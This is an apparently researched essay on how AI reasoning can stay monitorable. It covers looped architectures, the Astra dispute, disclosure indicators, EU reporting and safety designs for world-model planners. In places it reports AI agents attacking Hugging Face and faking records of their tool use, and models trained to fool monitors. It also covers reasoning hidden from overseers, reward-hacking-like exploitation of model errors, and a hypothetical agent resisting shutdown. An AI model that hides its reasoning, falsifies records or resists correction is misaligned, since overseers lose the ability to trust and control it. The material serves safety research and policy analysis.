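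The research model's time horizon without chain of thought rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. More passes also improved its results on tests with long inputs, but not on tests of factual knowledge. This fits the idea that looping gives a model more steps of reasoning without giving it more room to store facts.

As the number of passes rose, the chain of thought got shorter but stayed legible, and the model's scores on sabotage tests showed no upward trend. But in OpenAI's tests, longer chains generally gave the monitor more information, so a short, legible chain could still leave out what an overseer needs. The sabotage result is mildly reassuring, but a model with a horizon of 37 seconds can't plan much without writing out its reasoning, and a frontier model might behave differently.

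Performance on a test of serial reasoning kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had used in training. Someone who downloads a looped model like this one could therefore increase the number of passes after the developer has finished its safety tests. Researchers would need to test such a model beyond its default number of passes.

Thinking Machines Lab has also released the looped models to other researchers, who can now inspect the weights and repeat these measurements. The developer is entering early, while few companies openly use looping. The release lets safety researchers study the design without waiting for access to a closed model, and it doesn't commit anyone to a particular number of passes.

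### Better prediction also means less writing

Monitorability could fall even if every developer kept the ordinary transformer, as OpenAI's 2025 experiments suggested. OpenAI pre-trained increasingly deep and wide models over a hundredfold range of compute, then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks. At a given level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

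A larger study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, followed in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI measured two things that affect monitorability: how well a model works without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one. Better pre-training and some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains of thought. The researchers called both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

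They judged pre-training by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

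Pre-training mainly aims to lower perplexity, which might reward silent reasoning because much human text gives results without the working. A model given "17 × 24 =" predicts the next token better if it can do the multiplication before it writes anything. As it gets better at predicting such passages, it can do more calculation inside its layers.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) presents evidence that base models with lower perplexity become models that can do more without a chain of thought (CoT). The post argues that architecture can add to this effect, and calls for every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see whether a new model is much better at reasoning without a CoT than its perplexity would predict.

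A correlation across models doesn't prove that perplexity itself is the cause. Models that predict text better are usually newer and larger, and often differ in their data and later training too. The cause may not matter much to an overseer if developers keep improving all of these together, but it would matter to a developer who wants to reduce silent reasoning while preserving ability.

The UK AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its tests of frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

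### Which comparisons isolate looping?

Only Thinking Machines' experiment changes the number of passes while leaving the weights, data and training alone.

| Comparison | What differs | What it reveals about looping |
|---|---|---|
| One research model with one pass or three | Only the number of passes | The effect of extra passes in a model trained to use them |
| Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Training, and possibly data, size and architecture | Nothing that we can separate from the other changes |
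| OpenAI's 2025 family of models | Pre-training compute, depth and width | Nothing directly, though it shows an effect of scale |
| Models with different perplexities | Anything that improves prediction | At most a hint, if looped models do better in silence than their perplexity predicts |

Even the cleanest of these comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to use several passes may do unusually badly with only one. It may also miss an effect of training with loops, which could change what a model writes even when it runs only once.

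A better experiment would train three models on the same data: one with 22 layers, one that runs 22 layers twice, and one with 44 different layers. Comparing the two deeper models would show whether looping matters apart from depth. Researchers would then compare monitorability at equal ability and at equal compute, since a developer could use a more efficient architecture to save money or to build a stronger model. Researchers outside frontier companies could afford small versions, although the results might not hold at a larger scale.

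Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of Astra's change came from its architecture. If Astra does loop, and three passes affected it as much as they affected Thinking Machines' small model, looping would explain a 2.3-fold rise in its no-CoT time horizon. Other changes would have to explain a further rise of more than fourfold.

### How much could an architectural default protect?

Suppose safety researchers persuaded every developer to avoid looping. If three passes multiply the no-CoT time horizon by 2.3, and the horizon doubles every year anyway, the agreement would delay the loss of readable reasoning by about 15 months. This estimate is rough because it combines a result from one small model with a trend across many larger ones. The delay could still be useful, especially if researchers used it to develop monitors that don't depend on the chain of thought.

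Developers could also undo part of the benefit by adding ordinary layers. A limit on measured silent reasoning would be harder to get around than a ban on a particular design. It would also hold developers back more, because it could restrict improvements in pre-training that make models better at everything else. The 2025 appeal to keep reasoning readable recommended that developers consider monitorability when choosing an architecture, which is compatible with either kind of rule.

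The case for acting early is stronger for designs that carry an internal state from one token to the next. A few extra passes let a model reason for longer before it has to write anything down, but these designs could remove the need to write at all. If they became standard, even a weak model could do long chains of reasoning that overseers can't see, so improvements in pre-training would no longer be the main threat to oversight.

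Some other protections don't depend on the architecture, so developers can add them later. They can use a smaller model that reasons for longer, although this uses more compute and loses some ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. They can also ask the model follow-up questions about what it did. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, this generally helped if the monitor could read both the new answers and the reasoning behind them.

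Training may also make models easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing chains of thought that were informative about their final output. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to fool a monitor. In models without such damage, the method made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

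The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't directly learn to evade one. But it does reward the chain of thought itself, which can make an answer predictable without describing how the model reached it. The model can also still reason without writing its steps down. On a task short enough to fit within its layers, it might write a helpful explanation after training, but it wouldn't need one to reach the answer.

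## Did the agreement to keep AI reasoning readable hold?

In July 2025, before any frontier model was known to have a looped design, 41 researchers tried to keep AI reasoning readable. They asked developers to consider how their choices, including the choice of architecture, would affect an overseer's ability to follow a model's thinking. In September 2026, a news report said that OpenAI had used looping in its next flagship model, Astra. Several of the 41 researchers were soon arguing in public about what OpenAI had done.

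### What the signatories asked for

More than half of the authors worked at three of the companies they were addressing: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The outsiders included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. All the authors signed as individuals, so no company had agreed to anything.

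Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to help create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. A developer might also reconsider an architecture if overseers couldn't monitor its chain of thought, and record its decision in the system card if it released the model.

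The authors set no minimum score and assigned nobody to check. They described a case in which a developer might accept slightly less readable reasoning because supervising that reasoning had made the model behave much better. They left the agreement loose at least partly on purpose, because they thought a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its current form might get in the way of better safety methods.

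They also made no recommendation on whether users should see the CoT. Users could report problems in it, but a company that showed it to them would be under pressure to make it look harmless. OpenAI had already chosen to hide the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that it did so mainly to protect the text from that pressure and partly to stop competitors from training on it. OpenAI has since tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning process. Hiding the text may have kept it a more accurate record of the model's reasoning, but it also left outsiders dependent on what OpenAI chose to tell them.

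The appeal won some industry support. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish monitorability tests as an industry norm. It also recommended that they prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal".

### From the first report to the release

The Information published its story about Astra on 1 September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the story's main claims. A person with knowledge of Astra's development said that a technique called recurrent depth, another name for looping, had improved the model's performance. The technique also meant that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their thinking. The story added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. The technique resembled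 one in a paper that Korbak and colleagues had cited in 2025 as an example of what might make reasoning unreadable.

About four hours later, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* pointed out that he didn't deny using recurrent depth. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This sounds like an admission, although OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the architecture, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

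Within days, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's warning of a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with previous models. In the card, OpenAI also promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

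OpenAI had therefore done much of what the 2025 paper recommended. It had built tests, released most of them to the public, and published results that made its product look worse. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the advice on architecture. The paper's example was a design without a monitorable CoT, and Astra's CoT is still partly monitorable, so OpenAI could argue that the example didn't apply. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed that it made a decision about looping, so outsiders can't assess one.

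### Why critics feared the precedent

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". The 2025 paper made a recommendation but did not set a redline. Some safety researchers had come to treat the recommendation as a prohibition, although no developer had agreed to one.

Greenblatt's reaction was the most widely quoted. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes him as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal activations instead of in words. Greenblatt thought Astra probably used only a limited amount of it and still relied on written reasoning. He was most concerned that developers would scale up the technique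 until models reasoned almost entirely in a form people couldn't read.

Greenblatt was one of the outside researchers who investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. He said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had faked some of the records of their tool use, and he argued that if they had been able to reason at length without writing, they could have built up an elaborate false account of events with no sign of it in the text.

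Other critics were also less worried about Astra than about its successors. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but thought developers were now in something of a race to the bottom. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another co-author of the 2025 paper, wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but feared it could lead to models with many more loops. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the report "very bad if true". After Pachocki's statement, he called the news great because the change seemed minor, though he still wanted companies to go no further.

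This fear is reasonable even if Pachocki's figure is right. A company that has learned to train a looped model at frontier scale can add more passes later, and competitors now have reason to think the method works. But Pachocki was right that exaggerated reports could do harm, because a competitor that wrongly believed OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might see little point in keeping its own models' reasoning readable.

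Both risks were greater because nobody outside OpenAI could check the facts. Pachocki gave Astra's depth relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. The policy writer Dean W. Ball compared the argument to debating a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wanted independent experts to examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public.

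### Pachocki's case that the main threats lie elsewhere

Pachocki argued that monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, he cited better pre-training and models' growing control over their own reasoning. He added that private reasoning has become harder to separate from supervised output, because a modern agent mixes its reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and this training may affect the reasoning around them.

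Reports from other developers support him. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The reports of looping concerned only OpenAI, so this broader decline probably has other causes too.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that growing ability fully explains Astra's fall in monitorability. The post argues that the fall was well outside the earlier trend and that nobody seems to have predicted its size. It suggests other possible causes, such as changes in the training data or accidental pressure on the reasoning. The last is realistic because, according to the post, Anthropic's risk report describes such an accident at the company.

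OpenAI's position also shifted a little. In September, Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper who had since joined OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture. The November study by Pachocki and colleagues listed some architectural changes among the things that help models reason without writing. The two statements are consistent if monitorability would have fallen anyway and architecture made it fall faster. But the study supports the critics' view that architecture matters.

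Some OpenAI staff doubted that the convention was worth defending. Joshua Achiam called CoT too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety and thought it unwise to coordinate everyone around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful method early just because it will eventually fail, especially without a long-term replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now, but Achiam's warning matters more for researchers deciding what to work on over the next few years, because a convention that protects only written reasoning will lose value as models need to write less of it.

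### What the disclosures cover

Developers followed the appeal most closely in publishing measurements. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and gave all three identical marks. To select their measures, they began with 21 things that a developer could disclose about monitorability, scored each for qualities such as how informative it was and whether an outsider could verify it, and chose the most useful ones for each of five conditions that CoT monitoring depends on. About ten researchers commented on the scores, but the original paper's two authors did most of the scoring.

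| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Current practice at all three |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial, with different definitions |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the reasoning the model used | Partial, with no comprehensive set of tests |
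| Detection | How much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor | Partial, with no shared benchmark |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full, but on different tasks |

OpenAI was the first to report uplift in a standard release, in its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within months, all three developers were reporting it. No law specifically required them to, so this is good evidence that a convention can spread quickly among a few companies that already have the necessary tools.

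Faithfulness is harder to report because reasoning text can mislead in three ways, and no single test detects all of them. A model might settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which hints like those in OpenAI's intervention tests can expose. It might need to write something to reach an answer, but produce words that don't describe the calculation. Researchers can test whether the model relies on what it wrote by altering the text and seeing whether performance suffers. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, which researchers can look for by rewording the text without changing its meaning.

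Access to the raw reasoning matters most for enforcing any convention, because outsiders can't reproduce the other results without it. Developers have shown it to METR under agreed terms, but they are more cautious about sharing architecture. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to give evaluators architectural details that were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries a high risk of leaks. Achiam, commenting on the Astra story, argued that publishing technical methods helps competitors catch up. So companies would have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets to follow a safety convention about architecture, but not to follow one about test scores.

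Davies and Bearman hoped that disclosure would embarrass developers whose models became harder to monitor, and reassure each developer that its competitors were also making sacrifices. Astra was a test of the first idea. OpenAI's disclosure drew considerable criticism, but the company released the model anyway, and Davies and Bearman concluded that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Readable reasoning also doesn't protect anyone unless a person or a monitoring system reads it in time. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on them.

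### A duty to report in Europe

European regulators can ask developers for more information than the public sees. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers who sign must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the market. The report must describe the model's architecture at a high level, including how it differs from the developer's other models, and explain how the developer decided to go ahead.

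Signatories must report anything that materially changes the risks. The code's examples include a novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities and a chain of thought that people find harder to read, both of which closely fit the Astra dispute. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the developer immediately submits an interim version that includes this information. Developers must also outline the techniques they plan to use over the next six months, which could give regulators early warning of heavier looping.

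*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as the 2025 appeal turned into a filing with a regulator. The code and the position paper were parallel attempts to set the same default, but the code came out on 10 July 2025, five days before the paper, so the paper can't be credited with it.

The code is voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed in 2025. Since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

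These powers don't amount to a standard for readable reasoning. The reports can stay confidential, and a developer could decide that a small amount of looping wasn't a material change. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office depends heavily on developers' own definitions. A developer still decides what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to present these as choices. The code does give the regulator a way to learn whether Astra loops without relying on a leak or a social media post.

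### What working inside OpenAI gained

The case is also relevant to where safety researchers should work. Bengio, who had signed the 2025 appeal alongside staff of the companies it addressed, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October 2026. A month earlier, Pachocki had described the opposite strategy, writing that OpenAI's leaders had believed since about 2017 that they could influence the effects of powerful AI only from the frontier of research. He added that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. CoT monitoring, for instance, became possible because OpenAI had built reasoning models.

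Insiders achieved things that outsiders couldn't have. Starting with the first reasoning model, before the position paper existed, they kept the reasoning largely free of direct supervision. They built the tests that revealed Astra's decline and got the results into the system card. If their account is accurate, they also limited how far the company took looping. Korbak spent weeks investigating why Astra had become better at controlling its reasoning, work that required access to several generations of OpenAI's models.

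But they didn't stop the decline or secure a published limit. Three days after Fortune reported on the dispute, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and a signatory of the appeal, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns and called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. If the company's own chief scientist thinks the solution has to come from outside, a junior safety researcher there shouldn't expect to impose it.

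This doesn't show what would have happened if Pachocki had opposed the release. He thought Astra was significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and may have believed releasing it was right. It also doesn't show that leaving would have worked better. The outside critics learned of the problem from a leak and from measurements OpenAI's staff had published. If every safety-minded employee had left before September, OpenAI would probably still have released Astra, but with a less informative system card.

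The case for staying is therefore strongest for people who design tests, investigate causes or influence an architecture before training begins, and weaker for those who mainly want to make companies accept a limit. Adler and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI and could press publicly for an industry standard. Korbak wanted one too, and wrote while still at OpenAI that he would love frontier developers to commit never to train a frontier-scale model whose reasoning nobody could monitor. He has since left, according to a note on the November study.

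### Too late, too weak or too costly to follow?

The appeal came early enough to influence architecture. When it appeared, looping was a research idea that no frontier developer was known to use, and OpenAI had more than a year before Astra's release to consider the advice. Its staff say they held looping back to keep reasoning readable. If so, the convention, or the concern behind it, had some effect on the kind of decision it was meant to influence.

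The agreement was too weak to settle the dispute that followed. If it had set a limit on depth and had an outside body verify it, nobody would have had to rely on Pachocki's word. But a stricter rule on architecture might not have changed Astra much. Any limit set at twice GPT-4's depth or more would have allowed the model he described, and its reasoning would still have become harder to monitor.

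Developers also seem to have been able to do without the commercial advantage of looping. Kahn describes it as a way to make models cheaper to run while businesses are complaining about prices, though its clearest saving is in memory. A company could give up some of that saving and still compete. Giving up better pre-training, which also reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, would set it back much further. The 2025 appeal didn't ask developers to hold back pre-training, and they would have been very unlikely to agree if it had.

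So the appeal seems to have had some success against the smaller threat but almost none against the larger one. By December 2026, according to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond CoT monitoring. A convention to protect monitorability would have to limit what developers may release when monitorability declines, whatever the cause, and cover methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

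Proposals made since the dispute offer partial solutions. Davies and Bearman describe one by Greenblatt and two colleagues, who want developers to report the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify it. Developers would also publish a policy on which architectures could reduce monitorability and what evidence would rule that out. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who both co-wrote the 2025 paper, would require a developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. Under their rule, OpenAI would have had to establish how much any looping contributed to Astra's decline, instead of leaving outsiders to guess.

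## What can be settled early in world models and other non-language systems?

The 2026 dispute over readable reasoning concerned models that write down at least part of their thinking. An agent that plans with a world model may write nothing, because it compares predicted futures as lists of numbers. But it has a separate prediction for each action it considers and a formula for choosing among those predictions, both of which an LLM usually lacks. Researchers could inspect or constrain both if developers build them to allow it.

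### How an agent plans with a world model

Planning starts with an observation, such as a camera image, which the agent compresses into a list of numbers called a latent state. A planner proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the state that each would lead to. A cost function then scores every predicted state, with lower scores for better ones. The agent carries out the first part of the sequence with the lowest score, observes the result and plans again.

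Suppose a cart has to stop 10 metres away, and the penalty is the cart's distance from that point in metres. Each unit of force moves the cart 2 metres. The world model predicts this correctly for gentle pushes, but for hard ones it predicts only 1 metre per unit.

| Force | Predicted distance | Predicted cost | Actual distance | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 m | 4 | 6 m | 4 |
| 4 | 8 m | 2 | 8 m | 2 |
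| 10 | 10 m | 0 | 20 m | 10 |

The planner chooses a force of 10, and the cart overshoots by 10 metres. If the planner had considered only the gentle pushes, it would have chosen 4 and missed by 2 metres.

A wider search makes this kind of mistake more likely. If the model predicts a much better outcome than it should for one action in a hundred, a planner that considers 10 random actions has about a 10% chance of including such an action. A planner that considers 300 has about a 95% chance, and it will tend to choose that action because the error makes the action look best. Reward hacking is similar, except that the flaw is in the grader or the task instead of the prediction.

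### Longer searches can produce worse plans

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in three published world models. It tested a standard planner that samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples the next 300 from around those, and normally repeats this for 30 rounds. In one task, a simulated agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner's plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds.

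The cause was a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position, and the planner therefore chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

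In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. All the tasks were small simulations, and nobody has shown how often final plans fail this way in large commercial systems.

The model's own predictions were of little use for detecting plans that would fail. In the door task, the best warning score based on them was higher for a failing plan than for a successful one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped in that task but not in one where a robot arm moves a cube, because the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

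A repair that compares each plan with its own prediction worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the action between two successive predicted states. In the cart example, the network would estimate a force of 5 from a predicted movement of 10 metres. That doesn't match the planned force of 10, so the plan gets a penalty. This repair raised success in the door task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tasks where they measured it. But it brought no significant gain for planners that were already reliable, and the success rate of one fell from 67% to 52%. Doubling the rounds of search also reduced success in the door task to 65% with the repair in place, so more search may find ways around this repair too.

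Most benchmarks would miss this failure because they let the agent plan again after a bad start. The door task's usual rules allow this and stop each search after 10 rounds. Under those rules, the standard planner succeeded 88% of the time and the repaired one 89%. Replanning helps an agent that has missed a target, but it can't undo a collision. Researchers could therefore ask developers to report how often a single search finds a working plan and then abandons it. This test would be easy to make a default now, since it requires no retraining and about 50 problems are enough for a first check.

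Attackers could also cause such errors. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks that change a model's predictions so that an unsafe plan chosen by the attacker looks like the best one. *TRAP* (2026) found little research on the security of world models, most of it about tampering with them during training.

### Which choices are still open?

Someone has to decide what the cost function measures. In the experiments above, it measured how closely the predicted outcome resembled a picture of the goal. That is convenient, but it doesn't penalize the agent for what it breaks along the way. A developer could add a penalty for damage, let users write their own cost functions, or train a network to predict which outcomes people would like.

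The developer also has to decide whether training can change the cost function. A learned cost function can cover things that are hard to define, but it has errors that a planner can exploit. A fixed one is easier to check, but it still takes its inputs from parts of the system that keep learning. If an input gradually stops meaning "near a person", the cost function will have a different effect even though its formula hasn't changed.

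How much of a world model's predictions people can see depends on its design. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 works and compared several kinds of model. Compact latent states are efficient but may hide or discard information about hazards. Some models predict only what matters for the task's reward, which may leave out facts that matter for safety. Predictions in the form of video are easier to check, although a realistic scene can still get the physics wrong. Models that map objects and free space show most directly where a robot could go, but they may miss rare or hidden objects.

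Some developers use a world model only in training, where an agent practises on events the model predicts. After training, the agent can still repeat mistakes it learned from the model, but the model no longer produces predictions for an overseer to check. A rule requiring developers to keep predictions for inspection would therefore have to cover training too.

The last choice is what the agent should do in situations unlike its training data. It could stop, hand control to a simpler system, or avoid plans for which several world models predict different outcomes. In the door task, penalizing disagreement among five models raised success to 61%, well below the 76% from Tian and colleagues' check. Such a penalty can miss errors, because models trained on the same faulty data can make the same wrong prediction.

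Three research programmes have proposed broader answers to these questions. Each makes a different part of the system explicit so that people can constrain it.

### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

LeCun outlined a complete agent in 2022, while he was at Meta. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), its six modules include a perception module for the current situation, a world model that predicts what could happen next, and an actor that searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions. A short-term memory tracks states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

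The sixth module calculates cost and has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule. It is hard-wired, so training can't change it. The critic is trained to predict future intrinsic cost, which lets the agent take long-term consequences into account.

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents this approach as a route to AI that is "steerable and safe". The argument is that the agent acts only by minimising its cost function, so a rule in that function affects every plan. LLMs have no comparable place to put a rule, so developers can only train a model to follow it.

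By 2026 LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The same article describes preprints in which researchers close to LeCun found current models still brittle. LeCun co-wrote the paper on LeWM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested. LeWM can plan, but it uses a picture of the goal to do so, so those tests don't show whether a hard-wired cost would keep a capable agent safe.

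The strongest objection is that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost (Byrnes, 2023, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes points out that an agent driven by hunger has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power. Other goals create similar incentives, because most things are easier to achieve with resources and without interference.

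LeCun also suggested drives that favour kindness, such as finding people's company and praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines building these drives by having people rate video for five things: interaction with humans, human joy, human company, praise and pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the agent tries to raise the first four and lower the last. If each is scored out of ten and weighted equally, an ordinary friendly conversation might score 10 + 6 + 10 + 2 − 1 = 27. Strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank the agent would score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40. Unlike in the cart example, the agent could predict this outcome perfectly and the cost function would still lead it to do harm.

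One reply is that LeCun's paper was an early sketch that left every module vague, and that engineers will work out the details. LeCun has often compared AI safety to the gradual improvement of jet engines, and he told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Byrnes answers that motivation matters more than the other details because a mistake in it could produce a capable agent that resists correction.

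Byrnes has the better argument about general-purpose agents. Gradual improvement works when engineers notice failures and can recover from them, but in the door task the error rate looked normal despite a serious flaw. LeCun's design could help with narrow machines, though. Engineers can write down a limit on how hard a robot arm may press near a person. Keeping that limit in a separate module that training can't change would be a useful default, even if nobody can yet write a formula for kindness. That default would be harder to keep as tasks became harder to define, since the same difficulty led Christiano and colleagues to replace a written reward with a learned one.

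### Guaranteed Safe AI

A planner's plan can also be checked independently before the planner acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of systems with three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could produce a proof that it does, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

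Suppose the specification is that the cart must not reach a ledge 15 metres away. A verifier using the faulty model would approve a force of 10, because the model predicts that the cart will move 10 metres. A more cautious world model would predict a range of 1 to 2 metres per unit of force. The verifier would then reject a force of 10, which might move the cart 20 metres, and approve a force of 7, which could move it at most 14 metres.

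Caution makes the system less useful. If engineers allowed for up to 4 metres per unit of force, the verifier would reject any force of 3.75 or more. At the true rate of 2 metres per unit, every approved push would move the cart less than 7.5 metres towards its target.

The paper set out a framework, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded work on its components through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. Engineers already verify some software and control systems against precise specifications, but no general-purpose AI system is known to have a guarantee of this kind.

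The main objection is that a guarantee applies to a model of the world, which may differ from the world itself. An agent that sends emails can affect people in ways that nobody can list or calculate in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and that it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes where feasible. That is a good answer for a cart or a chemical plant, where engineers know which quantities matter. It is much weaker for an agent that negotiates with people, because deciding which effects matter is most of the problem.

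Developers could adopt part of the approach without waiting for complete proofs. If they stored the specification separately from the model and recorded the assumptions behind each approval, an outsider could tell whether a failure came from the model, the specification or the verifier. These practices would be easier to establish before developers merged all three into one trained network.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

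Bengio proposes building a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea under the name Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025, published a much more detailed version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues). The paper traces much of the danger from present systems to two causes. Imitating human text can teach a model human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for the effects of its answers can teach it to steer people.

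To avoid the first, developers would label the training data differently. If a company writes that its drug is safe, an LLM learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI would instead record that the company made the claim, and treat the drug's safety as an unknown fact that might explain the claim. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being safe, and the company would make the claim 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't. Given the claim, the system should report that the drug's chance of being safe is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, however confident the company sounds.

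Training would avoid the second by never rewarding a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of an action, including its own answers, but training would give it no incentive to favor one outcome over another.

Before releasing an answer, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. If the limit were a tripling of the odds, the program would release an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2% and withhold one that raised it from 1% to 5%. The same program could screen the actions of another company's agent.

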